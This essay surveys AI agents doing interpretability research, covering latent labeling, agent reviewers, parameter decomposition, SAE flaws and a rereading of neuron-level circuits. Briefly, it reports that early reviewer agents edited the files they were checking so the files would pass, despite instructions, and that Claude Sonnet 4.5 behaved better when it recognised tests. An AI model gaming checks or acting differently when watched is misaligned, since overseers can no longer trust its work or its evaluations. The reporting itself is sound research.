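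The agents tested some explanations well and others badly, sometimes with the same model. While looking for a latent for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded strongly to sentences about the animal. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the latent responded to these too, and rejected it because it seemed to detect the letters "cat". On another task, it designed the right test by writing matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but ignored the result and chose a latent for Portuguese that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

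### Agents that review research

If agents misread their own results, other agents might catch the mistakes. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which reviews interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results are reproducible, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

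Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, 10 replicating published work and 10 pursuing open questions, and people had written the other 10. Human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It usually took under half an hour to check an agent's project, while people took 2.2 hours on average. When it could not run code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

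It found some serious problems. An agent replicating the Mary and John circuit had written that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly favored the wrong name. In another project, the proposed circuit failed a random-baseline test because disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

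The 51 extra failures are probably not all real. Only one expert reviewed each project, while MechEvalAgent ran three times and counted a failure if any run failed. Some disagreements were minor, such as whether repeated code is redundant. But the experts rated the agent's reviews above 4.7 out of 5, so it seems likely that many of the extra failures were real.

Early versions of the reviewer sometimes edited the files they were reviewing so that the files would pass, even though their instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions mostly stopped the edits.

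### Whether any agent has questioned the unit

Most of these results concern labels. The table sorts them by the kind of error each method could reveal.

| Work | Wrong label | Dictionary artifact | Wrong kind of unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haklay and colleagues | Yes, and poor groupings of heads | No dictionary involved | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | No dictionary involved | No |
| Ma and colleagues, on close negatives | Yes | No | No |
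| Ma and colleagues, on reasoning | Yes | Only indirectly | No |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Yes | Partly, by flagging latents with several meanings | No |
| *SAEScientist-Bench* | Yes | No, the dictionary is fixed | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes, and faulty experiments | Only if the reviewed project tests for one | No |

No agent in these studies questioned whether latents or attention heads were the right units. FeatureExplainer came closest. When very different labels fit a latent about equally well, it reports them all and flags the latent as polysemantic, as it did for one that might represent either code and equations or medical research. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) also tests several explanations for each latent, because many latents respond to more than one pattern. Evidence that a latent is polysemantic is a reason to doubt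 that it is a good unit, but neither agent then looks for a better set of latents.

People, rather than the agents, drew the broader conclusions. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, the agent failed to beat one-shot labels. The researchers then suggested that the latents themselves might be the problem, since a latent that mixes several features has no good short label. They call their evidence weak, and it is, because their scoring method also penalized accurate labels.

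The experiments' setup partly explains why agents didn't go further. Haklay and colleagues told their agent to find a single hypothesis that covered most prompts, and the prompt for grouping components said that every component had to go into a group. If head 2.6 gives the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time, its label may be wrong, or the head may do several jobs, in which case a whole attention head is too large a unit. The instructions left the agent little room to report that a head does several jobs.

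The open-ended projects that Bai and colleagues reviewed gave agents more freedom to form hypotheses. But one of the questions was which circuits are related to sarcasm, and that presupposes that circuits are the right thing to look for.

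## Comparing rival decompositions, and what could show which is right

An agent that doubted whether latents or attention heads are the right units would need alternatives to test. Parameter decomposition provides some by splitting a network's weights, which stay fixed after training, instead of the activations it produces on each input.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

In May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere applied parameter decomposition to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They abbreviate their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, as VPD because they had already used APD for an earlier method.

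A weight matrix $W$ turns one vector into another. VPD writes it as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. $\Delta$ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

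Many different sums add up to the same matrix. VPD looks for one in which the network needs only a few subcomponents on any given input:

1. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 to 1.
2. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. If the importance is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If the importance is 0, the multiplier can be anything from 0 to 1.
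3. The language model runs with these altered weights, and training penalizes any change in its predictions.
4. An adversary searches within the same limits for the multipliers that do the most damage, and training reduces that damage too.
5. Further penalties keep the total importance low and discourage subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

Steps 2 and 4 are a stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the model's score for the word "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves that score unchanged, so the simpler test might classify both as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the score by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

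An SAE scores well if it reconstructs the activations at one point in the network, whether or not later layers use its features. VPD's subcomponents are parts of the network's own weights, and they are scored during training by their effect on the final output.

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 were important at each token. With all the subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the important ones on, it matched the original after about 8 to 12% of training. That lower range is similar to the figure for the GPT-4 autoencoder, although VPD replaced the weights of the whole model and the autoencoder replaced the activations at one layer.

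The decomposition also held up only against weak attacks. An adversary that took 20 steps to choose its multipliers moved the predictions by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of distance. With 160 steps, it moved them by 25. For comparison, removing all the weight matrices moves them by 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every possible attack, but that leaves open how much it should survive.

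Bushnaq and colleagues found that most subcomponents in an attention layer of their own model, including a pair involved in attending to the previous token, spanned several heads. If Pythia-160M works similarly, the already doubtful label "previous-token head" may be a poor description of its head 2.6, because no single head does the job. Bushnaq and colleagues say that spread-out weights are only weak evidence of this, but they also traced how pairs of subcomponents interact across heads.

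VPD and SAEs both assume that each part matters on few inputs. Both could therefore miss a mechanism that a model uses on almost every token, perhaps to keep track of a long-term goal. If neither method found such a mechanism, their agreement would be weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### A preregistered comparison

Subcomponents may be too small to be the right units. A mechanism that uses several directions at once, such as one that handles the line-length curve, would be split across several subcomponents. Researchers would then have to group them, and the result would depend on how they grouped them.

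In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, William Mayner compared ten ways to measure which subcomponents belong together. He preregistered the experiment, which appears on Goodfire's site for sharing research, by committing to a prediction and to rules for judging it before he saw the results.

He predicted that a method called Fisher would do best. Roughly, Fisher groups subcomponents if small changes to them would push the network's output in similar directions. Its main rival, coactivation, groups subcomponents that are important on the same inputs.

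The score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares a proposed grouping with the correct one. It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n - E}{M - E}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs that both groupings place in the same group, $E$ is the value of $n$ expected by chance, and $M$ is the average number of pairs that each grouping places in the same group.

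For example, suppose items 1 to 3 belong in one group and items 4 to 6 in another, but a method puts item 3 in the wrong group. The correct grouping puts 6 pairs of items together, the method's grouping puts 7 together, and they share 4 of these pairs. With 15 possible pairs, random groupings of the same sizes would share 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 on average. The ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, where 6.5 is the average of 6 and 7, so misplacing one item out of six lowers the score from 1 to 0.32.

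The main test used 20 published decompositions of small networks whose mechanisms can be read from their weights. Five came from VPD and 15 from its predecessor, which uses random multipliers but no adversary. Mayner also ran the methods on 27 decompositions with planted groups.

| Grouping method | ARI, 20 published decompositions | ARI, 27 planted decompositions |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 0.00 |
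| K-FAC, a gradient method that also uses the weights | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fisher | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Control that ignores direction | −0.02 | −0.09 |

On the published decompositions, Fisher did no better than chance and coactivation was almost perfect. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.99 to 1.02, and the result was similar in all four types of network. By Mayner's rules, this refuted the hypothesis.

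These scores depend on giving the method the correct number of groups, which nobody knows for a real network. But coactivation also beat Fisher in 99.6% of comparisons across a range of group counts. A more serious limitation is that the correct grouping sorts subcomponents by the input feature they handle. This suits a method that groups subcomponents important on the same inputs, so coactivation may do less well where mechanisms overlap more.

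Fisher beat coactivation on the planted decompositions, but coactivation failed a simpler test there. That test measures how well a method distinguishes pairs from the same group from pairs in different groups. Mayner had required a baseline to score at least 0.60 on it, and coactivation scored 0.47, slightly below the 0.50 expected by chance. He therefore treats Fisher's lead as specific to this setup and not as support for the hypothesis. Someone who had made no prediction in advance could have reported the 27 planted decompositions and left out the 20 published ones.

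Fisher can't easily tell two mechanisms apart if they respond to different inputs but have the same effect on the output. Mayner reproduced this weakness in constructed examples, where coactivation led by 0.48 when the inputs were unrelated. Over all the constructed examples, Fisher led by 0.16, but the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.34, so neither method was clearly better.

### The same methods on a language model

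Mayner also planned to test the grouping methods on VPD's 67-million-parameter language model. His plan required using different documents for choosing settings and for the final test. But the text had already been shuffled and had no document labels, so he could not meet this requirement, and the original question was left unanswered.

He then committed to an amended plan that separated sequences of text instead of documents. There is no known correct grouping for this model, so the plan was to score each method by how much the model's predictions changed when only some groups were active, with lower scores being better. K-FAC scored 0.011 worse than coactivation, and tangent-field, another gradient method, scored 0.013 worse. For scale, the three methods averaged 0.008 on the text used to choose the number of groups.

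Coactivation also did better in tests of particular behaviors. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", which the model continues with "her". Removing the groups that coactivation selected for this behavior made "her" about 1.5 million times less likely, while removing those selected by tangent-field or K-FAC made it only five or six times less likely. Switching on only the selected groups restored almost all of the behavior with coactivation and almost none with the other two methods.

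However, removing the groups found by coactivation also hurt the model's performance on unrelated text more. Those groups may have contained more of the network, which would make them look both more necessary and more sufficient. The result is good evidence for keeping coactivation as the default in this model, but weaker evidence that these groups are the network's own mechanisms.

Another planned comparison, of how groups interact, needed 256 matched pairs in each condition. Coactivation's groups yielded none, so this question also went unanswered.

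It is unclear how much of the work an agent did. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an agent that plans and runs experiments in Silico, the research platform the company sells. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports that all the company's researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. This makes it plausible that an agent helped, but doesn't establish that one did. Mayner expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition, while the method's own paper uses "adversarial", but this error doesn't affect the scores.

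An agent could follow the same design, whoever did the work. The design fixes the prediction, the baseline and the decision rule in advance, which makes it harder to keep only the flattering results. But all ten methods group the same kind of subcomponent, so the experiment couldn't show whether subcomponents are better units than latents, though it could show that one way of grouping them was wrong.

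### A contest between families

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, a different family of methods that use a few latents to predict a layer's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer, while each latent of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

They replaced all four of the model's MLP layers (the layers without attention) at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For a given number of active parts, VPD worsened the predictions less than either type of transcoder did.

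Even counting the active parts required deciding what one part is. A cross-layer latent writes to several layers, while VPD needs subcomponents in two matrices to cover a single MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed layer, and total active parameters, and VPD did better on all three.

But the comparison wasn't entirely fair, since VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, VPD's lead disappeared, though it still held up better when trained on one objective and scored on another.

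In the interpretability test, a language model was given several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and had to identify the one that doesn't. VPD scored about the same as ordinary transcoders, but only after Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importance values below 0.1.

VPD's clearest advantage was that it used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half or four times the usual number available. Transcoders used nearly every latent available to them, so larger dictionaries kept dividing the data further. VPD's count stayed steady because it can't easily split one mechanism into many specialized copies. Its tests switch some of the supposedly unneeded copies back on, which makes the output too strong. A steady count is encouraging, but it doesn't show that each run found the same subcomponents or that they were the right ones.

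Agents would help with comparisons like these because they could train each method on each objective and score every combination, so that no method wins merely because its designers chose the test. But if the winner still depends on the objective, someone has to decide which objective matters.

### Why activations may not be enough

There is a general argument for using more than the activations at one place.

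Two networks could be identical up to the layer where an SAE is trained, so that they produce the same activations there for pictures of colored shapes. Later layers might read color and shape separately in one network but treat each combination, such as a blue square, as a unit in the other. The SAE would receive the same data from both networks and learn the same dictionary, which could match the units of at most one network.

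Activations also contain patterns that come from the data and that the network may never use. The latents for single words in random networks are an extreme case.

The argument shows that activations from one place in a network can't settle which features the network uses. It doesn't show that any particular dictionary is wrong, and it is weaker against transcoders, which learn from a layer's input and output together. Weights are limited too, because a matrix doesn't indicate what its inputs represent. VPD needs text as well as weights, to estimate importance and to find out what a subcomponent responds to.

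A fair comparison of decompositions needs a standard that doesn't already favor one family of methods. The clearest standard is whether a method recovers known structure planted in a network, but whoever plants it has to choose what counts as a unit. Reconstruction accuracy can be measured on real networks, but a wrong dictionary can also reconstruct well. The remaining candidates are causal tests, simplicity and practical usefulness.

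### Causal tests and simplicity

Causal tests such as activation patching seem the natural way to choose between rival decompositions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts how many explanations pass these tests in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate circuit.

One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

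The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations. They also worked in the other direction, searching the network for two given algorithms, and found 159 places where one of them fitted perfectly under intervention, including matches for both algorithms.

One neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both false, about 0.5 when one is true, and 1 when both are true. The neuron computes "A or B" if a researcher counts anything above 0.25 as "on", and "A and B" if the threshold is 0.75.

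Non-identifiability means that the evidence and the rules together don't determine a single answer. As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts may exaggerate the disagreement, since some of the circuits could differ only by a connection that hardly matters. The networks were also trained to do very little, and the number of explanations fell when researchers trained them on more tasks at once, up to four. Real language models perform far more tasks, but they are also far larger, which may increase the number. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

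The researchers couldn't single out one explanation by its simplicity either, because many were about equally simple. They doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Which dictionary is simpler also depends on whether one counts all its latents or only those active at a time. For pictures that combine one of ten colors with one of ten shapes, a dictionary could have 20 latents, with two active for each picture, or 100 latents, with only one active.

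Stricter causal tests might rule out more explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, with a causal reason for each part it leaves out. VPD similarly requires that the unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination. Such tests need many more interventions than ordinary patching, so they are well suited to automated research, but more than one explanation might still pass.

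### Whether there is one right list of units

Many SAE researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of atomic units, which can't be split into smaller ones.

To test completeness, they added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured how well the combined SAE reconstructed its input. If reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the two dictionaries overlapped, and the combined SAE was representing the same thing twice.

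In one pair of SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE left out some of what the larger one captured, so it wasn't just a coarser version of it.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. The second SAE approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

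The sparsity penalty pushes large SAEs toward combining features. Suppose a network represents blue and square by two directions of length 1 at right angles. Representing a blue square with a separate latent for each direction gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between them reduces the penalty to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Only a large dictionary has room for a latent for every combination, and it can include these latents even if the network handles color and shape separately.

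This is strong evidence against reading features directly off a dictionary, but weaker evidence about what the network does. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of each latent was left unexplained. A network might also use "Einstein" as a unit even if its direction resembles those for other scientists, since similar directions could help it treat similar people alike. The meta-latents aren't clearly more basic either, because they come from another SAE with its own sparsity limit and resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

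Leask and colleagues studied only two models and didn't test the largest SAEs. They don't know whether canonical units exist. Bushnaq and colleagues say that components with all the properties they want are strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but only if one accepts that real networks have such mechanisms.

### Usefulness on practical tasks

If nobody can check a list of features against the truth, researchers can still ask whether it is useful. The competition in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* uses usefulness as its standard, which supporters of different units could accept.

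In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). They expected SAEs to do well on the new data because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

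Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the new data. No single latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 together could, and they worked on similar data but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, so that the probe combines many others, or it may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. Because the linear probe succeeded, this result counts more against the SAE's dictionary than against using straight directions as the unit, and it is no reason to give up on straight directions.

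*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first seemed good at spotting poor data and accidental correlations, but that simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

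Agents could speed up correction most directly by searching for strong baselines. This mainly means trying many simple methods and taking each one seriously, and people tend to stop when their preferred method is ahead. According to the same post, better reconstruction may not carry over to practical tasks, so agents would have to test the methods on those tasks directly.

DeepMind's team reduced its work on SAEs and later changed its approach more broadly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda described the change as a move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal and using whatever method works. In hindsight, the team thinks it should have measured its SAE research against such tasks, because it had improved reconstruction at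 a given sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable or what lower error would make possible.

In the main example, the rate of misaligned behavior in tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognized the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simpler method.

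But Smith and colleagues still think SAEs are useful for discovery. A linear probe needs labeled examples, so researchers must already know what to look for. An SAE can reveal something unexpected, and the team used theirs to notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples. Comparisons on known concepts therefore test SAEs where they are least useful.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the standard that interpretability must beat methods that don't look inside the model. It argues that under this standard, the research that survives will be whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for.

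These objections are strongest when the task is narrow. A lie detector could score perfectly by catching models that openly state their intention to lie, yet miss models that hide it. DeepMind's team acknowledges this danger and argues that a task can also test understanding. In one such test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to find it without being told what it was. Agents could repeat this with many planted goals and different decompositions. The test would have a known answer in a real language model, but that answer would be the goal, not the right units for decomposing the model.

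### Different units for different purposes

Perhaps researchers don't have to settle on a single decomposition. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A small dictionary might be best for a broad overview, and a large one for finding a particular chemical element. VPD might be better for editing weights. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

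This reply works well when the descriptions answer different questions, but less well for the XOR networks. There, the researchers fixed both the question and the level of detail and still found thousands of conflicting answers. If two accounts disagree about which steps a network takes, and where, they aren't both right just because both predict its output.

Whether more than one decomposition can be acceptable also affects what agents should look for. If several are acceptable, an agent could compare them task by task. If one did worse on a task, that would be a reason to use something else for that task, but it wouldn't show that its units were wrong in general.

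But what a decomposition leaves out matters for a claim about safety, and the smaller SAE left out "make sure". Agents could search for signs of deception in several SAEs, transcoders and parameter decompositions at once. If one search found a mechanism for deception that held up under intervention, that would refute the claim that the model had none. If no search found one, that would be better evidence of absence than finding nothing in a single dictionary, though all the searches would still rely on the assumption that each part matters on few inputs.

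## How the field has revised its basic units so far

Interpretability researchers have already replaced their basic unit once, when they moved from neurons to directions in activation space. In October 2026, one of the people whose work led to that move argued that it was a mistake. This history gives some idea of how people find errors in a field's basic units and how long they take, which is the time automated research would have to beat.

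### Two waves and two crises

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey tells this history in Thomas Kuhn's terms. A paradigm is the set of concepts, methods and standards that a field shares. In normal science, researchers use the paradigm to solve puzzles, and they encounter anomalies, which are results it can't explain. If enough anomalies pile up, the field enters a crisis and researchers start to debate its basic assumptions. Most of them may eventually move to a new paradigm. Sharkey thinks interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and has since gone through two smaller cycles of this kind, which he calls waves.

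In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked inside image models, found neurons that responded to recognizable things, and concluded that features were the fundamental units and that weights connected them into circuits. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, didn't fit this account. Sharkey traces the earliest report of them in deep networks to 2016, and in 2018 Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, stressed how much trouble they would cause. Little changed until 2022, when Elhage and colleagues worked out the superposition hypothesis in toy models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provided a new unit by 2023, about seven years after that first report.

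Neuroscientists had known about neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998 and had used a relative of SAEs since 1996. Sharkey thinks knowing this literature better would have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a lot.

SAE latents became the main object of study in the second wave, which has anomalies of its own. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Some features seem to need several dimensions, and it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. The paradigm doesn't explain why features are arranged geometrically as they are. Small dictionaries miss features, while large ones contain latents that aren't atomic. Sharkey thinks a crisis began in 2025, after Smith and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests.

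Sharkey tentatively suggests that parameter decomposition could start a third wave, with mechanisms replacing features as the basic unit. He writes that it could in theory resolve some of the anomalies he lists, but the methods available in 2025 were not yet scalable or robust enough to show this in practice. He helped develop parameter decomposition, so another researcher might have listed different anomalies.

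In the comments, Adam Shai rewrote part of Sharkey's argument with activations in place of parameters, to show that much the same case could be made for existing methods. Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that it keeps most of the second wave's ideas because he designed it to fix that wave's problems. Another commenter asked what would happen if a decomposition left one large component that nobody could explain. The components would still add up to the original weights, but much of the network would remain unexplained.

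The most important objection here is a commenter's complaint that Sharkey's history leaves out the wider literature on explainable AI. Researchers in that field had already discussed many of the same failures, so the commenter found SAEs' problems unsurprising and asked why it took so long for anyone to point them out.

The basic idea behind the random-network test was available five years before the first large SAE results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study that found a similar problem in feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input affected the output. A 2021 study found a similar problem in probes. Claude found a useful encoder in a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of, and an agent that read as widely might have applied the random-network test to SAEs sooner.

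### How long the flaws in SAEs took to surface

Sharkey dates the first large SAE results to 2023 and credits Chanin and colleagues with describing absorption in 2024. That same year, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* warned that inserting one of the best available SAEs into a language model usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq suspected that few people outside the field realized this, partly because most papers reported the damage on a linear scale, which makes it look small.

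| Flaw | Source | Year | Delay after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A latent splits into several in a larger dictionary | Anthropic's original SAE paper | 2023 | None |
| Inserting an SAE badly damages the model's predictions | Bushnaq | 2024 | 1 year |
| Absorption | Chanin and colleagues | 2024 | 1 year |
| Random networks get similar label scores | Heap and colleagues | 2025 | 2 years |
| Latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic | Leask and colleagues | 2025 | 2 years |
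| A linear probe detects harmful requests better | Smith and colleagues | 2025 | 2 years |
| SAEs with frozen random parts score nearly as well | Korznikov and colleagues | 2026 | 3 years |
| Latents don't recur after retraining | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | 2026 at the latest | At most 3 years |

The delays are differences between calendar years, so each could be wrong by almost a year. Each delay ends at publication, but in some cases people had the idea much earlier. For example, Anthropic had already tried SAEs on a random one-layer model in 2023. The table can also only include flaws that someone has found.

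Still, people found most of these problems within one to three years. That leaves agents some room to find them faster, especially where most of the delay came between having an idea and testing it on larger models. But every row in the table is about SAEs or the scores people use to judge them. None of these results showed that directions are the wrong unit, and the one clear attempt to overturn a choice of unit took much longer.

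### A famous circuit, reread

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked on early interpretability at OpenAI, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He writes that he now believes a network's own neurons are legible and that the field misread the evidence that turned it away from them, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to be superposition. The network appeared to store the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. They published the circuit in 2020, and it became the standard example of superposition in a real network.

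Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". If so, the network wasn't storing the car there. He also says this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), explains how the original mistake could have happened. Researchers used to study a neuron by having an optimizer generate the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training data had many pictures of cats and dogs, so the optimizer tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron was detecting something else. Cammarata's team constrained the optimizer so that its images activated the network more like real images do. They also looked at what made each neuron's activation most negative.

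With these tools, the neuron for cats and cars turned out to detect V shapes. It responds to fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water, while round things have the opposite effect. The "dog" neurons seem to detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which appear in many pictures of both dogs and cars.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

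This is good evidence that messy neurons aren't inevitable, but less direct evidence about the original model, which still has messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it unchanged. To explain those layers, he followed the least legible neurons he could find through training and saw them start responding to related inputs. He calls this recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

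The explanation is plausible, but it could become too flexible. Enough small steps can connect almost any two topics, so a researcher who looks for a path will probably find one. A stricter test would be to predict where each neuron in a half-trained network will expand next and see whether those predictions beat a random baseline.

Leiphone also describes a more direct test of superposition. Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten new neurons was interpretable but covered more than an original neuron did, and one combined the work of ten earlier curve detectors. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features.

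This result counts against the strongest version of the superposition hypothesis, but the layer may not be the best place to test it. Superposition works well only for sparse features, and curves are common in pictures. A network that stores thousands of rarely used facts would benefit much more from overlapping features.

### The audit of a language model

Cammarata's team then studied neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They treated a neuron's strong positive activations as one pole and its strong negative activations as another. In a preliminary audit, they estimated that about 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

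Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the audit includes. Weaker activations tend to bring in more related topics. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, and its weaker activations include stories about other voyages and steam engines. The audit tool reported unrelated jobs for this neuron because it considered only the preceding text, but often the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat".

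These figures differ greatly from earlier ones. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started introduced automatic labeling. He writes that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

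If he is right, early automation supported the wrong picture. The reason is easy to see if we write the measured share as a product:

$$\text{measured share} = c \times s$$

Here $c$ is the share of neurons that a short label could describe, and $s$ is the share of those neurons for which the pipeline finds a good label and identifies it as good. A result of 1.7% could mean that 2% of neurons are describable and the pipeline succeeds on 85% of them, or that 85% are describable and it succeeds on 2%. Labeling more neurons makes the 1.7% more precise but doesn't help distinguish between these two explanations.

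Researchers could separate the pipeline's success rate, $s$, from the share of describable neurons by running the same pipeline on neurons whose functions they already know. If it labeled half of those correctly, $s$ would be about 0.5 and the share of describable neurons would be about 3.4%. Barez and colleagues recommend this calibration for automated pipelines in general, and it matters as much for negative results as for positive ones.

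The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't show how much the tools improved or how much cleaner the models became, because the model, the tools and the standard all changed between 2023 and 2026. The OpenAI project scored how well labels predicted activations, while the Qwen audit judged how many functions each pole had.

Researchers may have abandoned neurons because they blamed the unit when the tool was at fault. This is almost the reverse of the amplification worry, which is that researchers protect a bad unit by blaming the label or the tool whenever a prediction fails. If they did blame the wrong thing, the whole field accepted a false refutation and spent years working on dictionaries that may not have been necessary. Agents that produce many refutations with poor tools could repeat this mistake as easily as correct it.

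### What agents did and what a person did

Cammarata wants researchers to return to studying neurons and circuits directly and to "run experiments at agentic scale to test explanations". In his own work, according to Leiphone, automated agent tools traced gradients through the car and dog circuit and ran ablations on it, which helped establish what the "dog" neurons respond to. Agents did the same kind of work in the experiments on known circuits.

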